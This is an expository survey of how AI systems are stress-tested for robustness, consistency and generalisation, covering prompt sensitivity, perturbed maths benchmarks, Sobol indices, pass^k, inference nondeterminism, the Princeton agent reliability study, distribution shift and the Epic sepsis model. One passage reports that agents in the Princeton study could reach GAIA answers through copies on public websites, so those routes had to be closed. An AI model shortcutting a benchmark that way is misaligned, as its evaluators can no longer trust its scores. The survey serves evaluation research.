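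Results for recent large models are more reassuring. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares three prompt styles on 1,037 questions from the US law-school admission test and reports no significant effect for any of eight models. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the data were precise enough to establish that any difference was below 2 points. The data for the small models were less precise, so a larger effect could have gone undetected. The frontier models also scored 97% to 99%, which left few borderline answers that a change of prompt could alter. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that the scores of two models with 7 billion parameters fell by 6 to 10 points when the questions were reworded.

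Model size does not reliably predict how much accuracy varies between prompts, at least among small models. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found no significant correlation between size and spread on any of five benchmarks, though ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the spreads ranged from 3 to 92 points. A spread of 92 points means that accuracy under one prompt was below 9%, whereas guessing would give about 50%. The most likely explanation is another scoring failure.

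A prompt that corrects one error can cause others. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 applied a set of eligibility rules with nested exceptions to 68 cases. It got 61 right and wrongly rejected the other seven in all ten runs. A revised prompt, which told the model to consider each exemption separately, reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but introduced 20 wrongful approvals. The study promotes a competing product, whose developers have withdrawn some earlier results. They also found that the same model made only one error with the original prompt a month later, so the figures illustrate the problem but do not describe the model's current behaviour.

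### Mathematics problems with new names and numbers

A program can change the details of a mathematics problem and calculate the new correct answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning.

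Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that chance could produce much of the variation between versions. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each problem, chance alone will typically spread its scores on 50 sets of 100 problems from about 90% to 100%. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, as when 4 × 8 becomes 47 × 86. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication has a real weakness, but not the one that Mirzadeh and colleagues claimed. Chance and arithmetic explain the effect of the irrelevant remark less well, because the remark doesn't change the required calculation.

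Scores fell further on harder problems. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) altered the variables and constants in 100 problems from a university competition, and the score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 41.9% to 22.3%. A drop of almost 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance, and a plausible cause is that the model had already seen the published problems. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates small edits that keep the same solution method from edits that require a different one. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points on the problems that required a different method. That drop is weaker evidence of instability, because the new problems may be harder. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages don't describe current ones.

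### Gradients, one-at-a-time variation and Sobol indices

Sensitivity analysis measures how strongly the output depends on each input. The gradient takes the least computation, but it describes the output's response at only one point. One-at-a-time variation covers a wider range. The tester starts from a baseline, varies one input across its possible values, and returns it to the baseline before varying the next.

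Changing one condition at a time does not show how conditions interact. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 2% of people on a clear day, 4% on a clear night and 5% on a foggy day. A tester with only these results would add the two increases and expect it to miss about 7% on a foggy night. The true figure could be 30%, but the tester would have to test on foggy nights to find out.

Sobol indices measure interactions by dividing up the variance of the output. The first-order index of an input is the share of the variance that the input explains on its own, averaged over everything else. The total index also includes all of its interactions. For an output *y* and an input *x*ᵢ,

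first-order index = Var(mean of *y* for a fixed *x*ᵢ) / Var(*y*),

total index = mean of (variance of *y* when only *x*ᵢ varies) / Var(*y*).

Suppose *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂, where each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, so both have mean 0 and variance 1.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |

The four values of *y* have mean 0 and variance 2. The average of *y* is 0 whether *x*₂ is +1 or −1, so the first-order index of *x*₂ is 0. But if *x*₁ stays at +1, changing *x*₂ moves *y* between 2 and 0, which gives a variance of 1. The variance is also 1 if *x*₁ stays at −1, so the total index of *x*₂ is 1/2 = 0.5. For *x*₁, the first-order index is 0.5 and the total index is 1. Any independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1 give the same four indices.

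Varying one input at a time around the average point, where *x*₁ = 0, would show no effect from *x*₂, because *y* is 0 there whatever *x*₂ is. The gradient with respect to *x*₂ is also zero there. Similarly, the wording of a prompt may have almost no effect on average accuracy but a large effect on particular questions.

The indices take many runs to estimate. A standard sampling scheme needs *N* × (*k* + 2) runs for *k* inputs, where *N* is often in the thousands. With *N* = 1,000, three inputs such as fog, light and blur need 5,000 runs, while the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet photograph would need over 150 million. Testers therefore first describe the changes with a few parameters.

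The usual calculation also assumes that the inputs vary independently. If a tester of a medical model draws age and smoking history separately, some of the simulated patients will have smoked for longer than they have been alive. The model's output for these impossible patients affects the indices as much as its output for real ones. The tester can exclude them, but that makes age and smoking history dependent, so the variance can no longer be divided into a separate share for each.

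### The CLEVER score

A Lipschitz certificate needs a proven limit on how steeply a network's scores can change. In 2018, Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER, which estimates this limit from samples. It draws many batches of random points near an input *x*, measures how steeply the margin between the top class and a rival changes at each point, and keeps the steepest value from each batch. It then fits an extreme-value distribution, a statistical model of maxima, to these values and uses its upper end as the estimate of the steepest slope. The CLEVER score is the margin at *x* divided by this slope, capped at the radius of the sampled region. It estimates the minimum size of perturbation needed to change the label.

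In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, the margin at (0.5, 0.2) is 0.4. If the program samples points up to 0.3 away, the steepest slope is 2, so the score is 0.4/2 = 0.2. This equals the distance to the nearest error.

Goodfellow objected in the same year that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, and that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate robustness just as it misleads attacks. The rounding layer in the section on attacks is an example. When each input is rounded to the nearest 0.1, the slope is zero at almost every sampled point, so CLEVER gives its highest possible score, 0.3. But lowering *x*₂ by just over 0.15 makes it round to 0, which removes the margin. More samples would not help, because the points where the rounded value jumps take up no area and random sampling almost never lands on one.

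Weng and colleagues responded by replacing such a layer with a smooth approximation when computing the slope. For the rounded network, this brings the score back to 0.2, which is better than 0.3 but still above the true distance of 0.15. ISO/IEC's draft describes a similar estimate based on extreme values, and advises testers to use it only to compare models, not as an absolute measure of robustness.

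### Relevance maps

A relevance map shows how much each part of an input influenced the output, for instance by colouring the pixels that most affected a radiograph's label. If the coloured region is a hospital's marker in the corner of the film rather than the lung, a radiologist has good reason to distrust the label even when it is correct. ISO/IEC include relevance among the properties that testers can assess statistically.

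However, each map describes a single input, and the map for another input may look quite different. In *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂, the gradient with respect to *x*₂ equals *x*₁, so it is 0 at *x*₁ = 0 and 5 at *x*₁ = 5. Neither value describes the whole function. ISO/IEC warn that generalising from such maps is difficult when inputs have many dimensions. A person also has to interpret each map, and extending their judgement from a few maps to the whole domain amplifies their bias. Even if the maps for a hundred radiographs look sensible, the program may still rely on the corner marker in the next one.

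## Repeated runs: consistency across samples, training seeds and versions

A system can give different results for the same input. A language model may produce different words each time it runs. A developer who retrains a network from a different random starting point gets a slightly different network. A supplier may also replace the model with a new version. Testers measure this variation by repeating the run, repeating the training, or comparing the old and new versions on the same items.

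### pass@k and pass^k

If an agent has probability *p* of solving a task on each of *k* independent runs, the chance that at least one run succeeds (pass@*k*) is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the same formula as for repeated attacks. The chance that all *k* runs succeed (pass^*k*) is *p*ᵏ.

For a task that the agent solves 80% of the time, pass@5 is over 99.9% and pass^5 is about 33%. Pass@5 is relevant if someone can recognise a success and discard the failures, as a programmer can with automatic tests. Pass^5 is relevant for customer service, where it gives the chance that five customers with the same request all get the right result.

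*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^*k*, the chance that an agent solves a task on all *k* tries, to test agents that handle requests from a simulated customer. An agent passes if it leaves the company's database in the correct state and gives the customer the required information. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but only about 25% on all eight tries. If every task had been equally hard, the eight-try figure would have been 0.61⁸, or 2%. It was much higher because GPT-4o solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

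In practice, testers don't know *p*. They have *n* runs of a task, of which *c* succeeded. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^*k* as the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded:

pass^*k* ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With four successes in five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, which is too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the square by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

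### Scores from a single run

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the common practice of reporting only pass@1, often from a single run. A stable average can hide unstable results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent under identical conditions. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Of the 32 test points behind that score, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

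*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for an Anthropic Sonnet model, which attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Repeat runs tended to score lower on tasks the benchmark had recorded as successes and higher on those it had recorded as failures, as one would expect if luck contributed to the recorded results.

Extra runs, however, make the average only slightly more precise. For the same model, the variance between tasks was 0.143 and the variance between runs of one task was 0.040. With 87 tasks, five runs instead of one would shrink the 95% margin of error from about 9.0 points to 8.2. Testers therefore need more tasks to get a more precise average and more runs to measure consistency. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between tasks from variation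 between runs for this reason.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by computing a probability for every possible next token and picking one. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a less probable token. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

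Thinking Machines Lab tested this assumption in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by sending a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The same request can give different results because rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the sums. Repeating exactly the same batch gives exactly the same numbers, but users can't control how many other people send requests at that moment.

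The tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the answers can differ greatly.

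Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size to measure the effect on test scores. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. The competition has only 30 problems, so each changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, these standard deviations fell to 0 and 0.12 points.

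Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by keeping the order of the additions the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, this raised the processing time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster implementation of the same approach. These methods make results repeatable, which helps people investigate failures. However, the choice between two nearly tied tokens remains arbitrary, and adding a comma to the prompt may still change the answer.

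### The Princeton study of agent reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University examined whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after excluding another 24 with known errors.

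Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team also tested the agents with five paraphrases of each instruction, written in the casual style of real users, with injected tool faults, and with changed field names and date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. A language model, GPT-4o, checked the records for rule violations. From these data the team calculated twelve metrics:

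| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of resources |
| Robustness | Share of accuracy kept under tool faults, changed data formats and paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination between successes and failures; Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation; mildness of the violations that occur |

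#### The outcome-consistency score

For each task, let *p̂* be the share of runs that succeeded. Then

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)².

Two agents can have the same 50% accuracy but different consistency scores. The first always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so 2*p̂* − 1 is 1 or −1 on every task, and it scores 1. The second has a 50% chance of passing each task, so with many runs *p̂* is close to 0.5 and it scores about 0. With only five runs, the successes can't split evenly, and the second agent would score 0.2 on average. The published scores therefore somewhat overstate agents' consistency.

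An earlier version of the formula scored a task as zero whenever the runs disagreed, even if four out of five succeeded. The 30% to 75% range for outcome consistency in Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *New Paper* dates from that version. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent, which solves 16.7% of tasks, scores 0.80, mainly because it fails many tasks on every run.

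#### Findings

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Over about two years, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The three companies' models had similar scores.

Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with size. Reasoning models were more reliable than others, but their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy.

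Tool faults and changed data formats reduced accuracy very little, whereas paraphrased instructions reduced it substantially for several models. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but the fault test was mild. The program injected a fault into 20% of calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have returned an error to the agent.

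Calibration improved in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Models generally got better at telling successes from failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare.

On harder GAIA questions, resource use became less predictable for most models, and calibration and discrimination got slightly worse. Outcome consistency rose with difficulty for some models and fell for others, and robustness showed no clear pattern. Predictability and safety were better on the 26 checked airline tasks than on the full set for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness were not reliably better.

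#### Why the average leaves out safety

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide rare disasters. Their safety score has the same weakness. It multiplies the violation rate by the average severity and subtracts the result from 1, so an agent that causes the worst category of harm in 1% of tasks still scores 0.99. They treat safety as a constraint, meaning that good results elsewhere can't offset any decline in it, and for that purpose the separate violation counts are more useful than the score.

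#### Limits, and evidence from later models

The paper lists several limits. The study used two benchmarks, with one set of tools and instructions for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. The choice of metrics is partly subjective. Running agents at temperature zero may overstate the reliability of those that need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy. Three routes by which agents could reach the GAIA answers, including copies on public websites, also had to be closed.

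The comparison with accuracy also depends on how the team built the score. Robustness makes up a third of it, and even the least accurate agent scores 0.92 on robustness, which leaves little room for improvement. This may explain part of the slow progress, but it less easily explains the lack of progress in consistency on GAIA.

Other tests suggest that some stronger models are much more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, over three runs of each diagnostic case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but the share solved on some runs and not others was 7–8%, compared with 32–36% for Luna.

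*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, running each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 solved 66.5% of tasks on an average run and 47.5% on all 20 runs. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra was about as accurate as Kimi-K3, at 58.3%, but the published standard errors imply an outcome consistency of roughly 0.86 for Astra and 0.51 for Kimi-K3. Models with similar accuracy can thus differ greatly in consistency, which supports the Princeton team's case for measuring the two separately. The results also suggest that the Princeton team's finding of little progress may not hold for the newest models.

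### Training seeds and underspecification

Before training, a program sets the network's weights to random numbers, and during training it presents the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Developers usually test one trained copy and assume that another seed would have produced an equivalent network.

D'Amour and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training problem is underspecified if many networks fit the available data equally well but behave differently on other data. In one of their examples, early cases in an epidemic grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Daily rates of 0.3 and 0.1 give the same early growth as rates of 0.5 and 0.3, so early case counts fit both pairs equally well. Yet a standard epidemic model predicts that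 94% of people will eventually be infected with the lower pair of rates and 68% with the higher pair.

The researchers found the same problem when they trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their seeds. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs but varied much more on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, particularly pixelated ones. Classifiers for diabetic eye disease that did equally well on the usual test set also differed in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

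A developer can't find these differences by adding more test images from the original source. A stress test result also applies only to the copy tested, so a company that retrains its network has to repeat the test. To judge a training method instead of a single network, researchers need to train several copies and report the spread of results. This is affordable for a small classifier but rarely for a large language model. Even with several copies, researchers will find only the differences they thought to test for.

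### New versions: churn and negative flips

Prediction churn is the share of inputs on which an old and a new version give different outputs. A negative flip is an input that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Neither the churn nor the negative flip rate can be calculated from the two versions' accuracy alone. Suppose an update to the tuberculosis program corrects 50 errors and introduces 30 new ones in a set of 1,000 labels. The number of correct labels rises from 900 to 920, the churn is 8% and the negative flip rate is 3%.

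New errors can do more damage than old ones, even when there are fewer of them. Radiologists who have learned which images the old version gets wrong will double-check those, but they have no reason to distrust the new version on images the old one got right.

For language models and agents, random variation between runs can look like the effect of an update. If two identical versions each solve every task 80% of the time, comparing one run of each will show a negative flip on 16% of tasks on average (0.8 × 0.2). Testers therefore need to run the old version twice and use the differences between those runs as a baseline. For a retrained classifier, the equivalent baseline is the churn between two copies trained on the same data with different seeds.

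Rabanser and colleagues warn that an update can change an agent's reliability in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. They recommend automatically testing consistency, robustness, predictability and safety after each update, and raising an alert for any statistically significant change.

### Whether consistency is worth having

A system can be consistently wrong, as the least accurate Princeton agent's consistency score of 0.80 illustrates. Developers still have reason to work on consistency as well as accuracy. At equal accuracy, an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage, because its developers can identify those tasks and either fix the fault or send the tasks to a person. A system that is always right would also be perfectly consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues say that current agents are far from that point.

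The argument for preferring consistent errors is convincing only if someone can find out which tasks produce them. Inconsistent errors are easier to find because repeating the run can expose them. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of being right on each run, at least three of five runs will be right 94% of the time, so a majority vote removes most of its errors. Voting can't correct an error that occurs every time. It is also less useful for agents that take actions, such as issuing a refund, because the action may take effect before a second run gives a different result.

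Consistency can also be unwanted. A brainstorming tool shouldn't produce the same ideas every time, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic output for language models in general. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the value of consistency depends on the use, and they let testers reweight or leave out any metric. For example, they suggest leaving out the consistency of action sequences for open-ended creative work. Outcome consistency can still be useful there. Someone who asks for a children's story may want a different plot each time but will want every version to be suitable for children.

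## New test data: generalisation to other places, times and populations

The held-out Shenzhen images could not show how the tuberculosis program would perform elsewhere, and most test sets have the same limit. Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that test data almost always come from the same samples as the training data, whereas a system in use will meet different situations. If one patient contributes five radiographs, a random split will probably put some in the training set and some in the test set, and a network can then score well by remembering that patient's ribs. To measure generalisation, testers need data from another hospital, year or population.

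### Covariate, label and concept shift

Suppose a US hospital installs the tuberculosis program from Shenzhen. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer for any given input the same. For example, the US scanners might produce grainier images, or the patients might be older. Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while the images within each class look as they did before. This would happen if tuberculosis were rarer at the US hospital. Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same image. An example would be if the Shenzhen radiologists labelled healed scars as tuberculosis and the US hospital counted only active disease.

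Label shift can make a program less useful while its accuracy rises. Suppose the program detects 90% of tuberculosis cases and clears 95% of healthy people both in Shenzhen and at a US clinic. If half of the Shenzhen test images show tuberculosis, its accuracy there is 92.5%, and 95% of its positive results are right. If 1% of the clinic's patients have the disease, its accuracy there is 95%, but only 15% of its positive results are right.

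A tester can calculate those US figures from the two detection rates and the local share of cases, without running a new test. Covariate shift requires a test on new images, and concept shift also requires new labels, because the images alone would not reveal it. A move between hospitals usually involves all three kinds of shift.

### The ImageNet replication

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a new test set with no distribution shift from the original. Researchers had tuned networks against the same test images for almost a decade, and the team wanted to know whether this had inflated the scores.

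For ImageNet, the team took candidate photographs from Flickr, the original source, and kept to uploads from a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw grids of 48 images and ticked those that showed a given object, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency, which indicates how easily people recognise the object. The grids also contained original ImageNet photographs, so the team could estimate how selection frequencies were distributed in the old set and choose ten new images per class to match.

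| Network | Original images | New images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 |
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every network lost accuracy, but the ranking hardly changed. A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

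With 10,000 images, chance explains at most one percentage point of the difference in accuracy between the old and new test images. Tuning to the old images is also an unlikely cause, because each further point of accuracy on them came with 1.11 points on the new ones. Tuning should have affected the later, more heavily tuned networks most, which would have made that figure less than 1. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have widened the difference by about the same amount for every network, which would not change the figure.

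They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and showed how much the selection rule affects accuracy. When they accepted only images that at least 70% of workers had ticked, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. When they used the ten most-ticked images per class, the networks scored 2.1 points higher than on the original set. All three versions contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool.

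Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then argued that the matching had failed. They compare it to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads, by flipping every coin ten times and picking the fair ones that land heads each time. The chosen coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but each still has only a 50% chance of landing heads on the next flip. Raw Flickr photographs are on average harder to recognise than ImageNet's, which people had already filtered, so a high score from ten workers is more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr photograph than for an ImageNet one.

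When 40 new workers judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. After correcting for this difference, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 points (± 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Two simpler corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points unexplained. By all three estimates, the selection effect explains at least half of the drop.

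The correction undermines the idea that networks lose 11 points on equally easy images. It doesn't affect the ranking, which matters more to someone choosing between networks. It also doesn't fully account for the networks' lower accuracy, since Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 images as on the old ones.

### Effective robustness

Because accuracy on old images predicts accuracy on new ones so well, a high score on the new images may only mean that a network is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtract the predicted score:

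effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on standard data),

where β is the line fitted to ordinary networks. Take the ImageNet line above, and a network that scores 80% on the original images and 72% on the new ones. The line predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%, so its effective robustness is 3.4 points. A second network scores 85% and 74%. Its predicted score is 74.2%, so its effective robustness is −0.2 points, even though it is the better choice for new images.

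A training technique can also raise a network's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on new images. Suppose a network on the line scores 80% on the original images and 68.6% on the new ones, and after special training it scores 70% and 62%. The line predicts 57.5% on the new images for the retrained network, so its effective robustness is 4.5 points, although its accuracy on those images has fallen by 6.6 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy on the new images relative robustness, and require a useful technique to improve both measures. On neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those based on ResNet-50 had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

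The study covered 204 ImageNet networks. Most techniques for improving robustness, including those that helped with artificial corruptions, gave little or no robustness to natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and it did not do so reliably. Among the more accurate networks, the largest gains on new datasets were around 2 points, and one network trained on 300 million images scored −0.23.

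### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general the straight-line pattern is, using more than 3,000 trained models of many kinds. They transformed the accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function used earlier for randomized smoothing, because the fits are closer on that scale. The line explained 99.6% of the variance between models for the ImageNet replication and 98.4% for satellite images from later years than the training data. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

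Recht and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Give every image a difficulty and every model a skill *s*, and let the chance of a correct answer depend only on skill minus difficulty. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

A new test set has a different μ and σ, but each model's skill *s* stays the same, so the transformed accuracies on the two sets fall on a straight line. This derivation assumes that a single skill carries over to the new data, which is false if the training problem is underspecified.

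Where accuracy on new data rises linearly with ordinary test accuracy, a buyer can choose a model by its ordinary test score. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates accuracy on unlabelled new data from how often pairs of networks give the same answer.

### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues found large exceptions. In Camelyon17-WILDS, a model has to recognise tumour tissue on slides from a hospital that supplied no training data and stains its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

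Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked at the same slides more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained the last layer of ten networks, using ten random seeds for each and one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the hospitals in the training data and lowered it at the new one. The pattern became clearer when they trained the networks to rely on different features. It disappeared when they kept only the models from the tenth pass and plotted all ten networks together. They argue that earlier studies missed the pattern for this reason. They found similar trade-offs, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

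The likely cause is a shortcut that raises accuracy in one place and lowers it in another. A network that relies more on the grass around cows does better on ordinary test photographs but worse on a cow in a desert. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data can have the same effect when the inputs contain many irrelevant features. A developer who stops training at the highest ordinary test score would then discard the models that work best elsewhere.

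The line may also hide failures within a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of items on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test set. Searching for such items will exaggerate the effect somewhat, but the items also had recognisable themes, which chance alone would not produce.

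*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* is more critical, arguing that most leading benchmarks still show the correlation because their shifts don't make any useful shortcut harmful. On this view, the close fits describe the benchmarks researchers chose to build, not shifts in general. The tumour slide results support this, since the correlation broke down under a change that any hospital chain could encounter.

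### WILDS and worst-group accuracy

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with real shifts, including Camelyon17 and the satellite images, so that researchers do not have to depend on artificial shifts. For several of these datasets, the tester calculates accuracy separately for each group and reports the lowest, called worst-group accuracy.

In the satellite dataset, FMoW-WILDS, models classify the type of building or land use in an image. They train on images from 2002 to 2013, and the shifted test uses images from 2016 onwards. Koh and colleagues' standard network correctly classified 59.7% of held-out images from the training years and 53.0% of the later ones. Its worst-region accuracy fell much further, from 58.3% to 32.3%. Africa had the lowest accuracy on the later images, so the overall 53.0% is a poor guide to how well the network would work there.

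Average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on a rare group. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), a standard network that detects blond hair in celebrity photographs has an average accuracy of 95.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 44.9%. Such networks usually do worst on blond men, who make up about 1% of the training photographs, so getting half of them wrong lowers the average by about half a point. Averages can also hide differences between detectors. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares two detectors of fake news on Chinese social media that have almost the same average accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but score 86.96% and 89.66% on their weakest topics.

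The lowest of several group scores is partly due to chance. If a system has a true accuracy of 90% on each of ten groups, and the tester has 100 items per group, the measured worst-group accuracy will average only about 85%. The tester also has to choose the groups beforehand, and the make-up of a group can change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a training method whose worst-group accuracy fell by about 35% when the make-up of the smallest group changed.

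### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. The record-keeping software that Epic Systems supplies to many US hospitals included a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the program, although there was little independent evidence of how well it worked.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts would have been correct, so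 clinicians would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Part of the difference came from how performance was measured rather than from the move to Michigan. Wong and colleagues calculated the figure of 0.63 by counting each stay once, using the highest score before sepsis began. When they instead tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.76, close to Epic's lower figure. They also defined sepsis differently from Epic. The alert figures are harder to dispute, because they describe what the hospital's staff would have experienced.

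In a later study in the same hospital system, Kamran and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 stays and again measured an AUROC of about 0.62 for scores calculated before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores calculated after clinicians had begun tests or treatment for sepsis, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The program's predictions had apparently relied on signs in the record that clinicians already suspected sepsis. A test at another hospital would not necessarily reveal this problem, because clinicians there also order antibiotics before the diagnosis is official.

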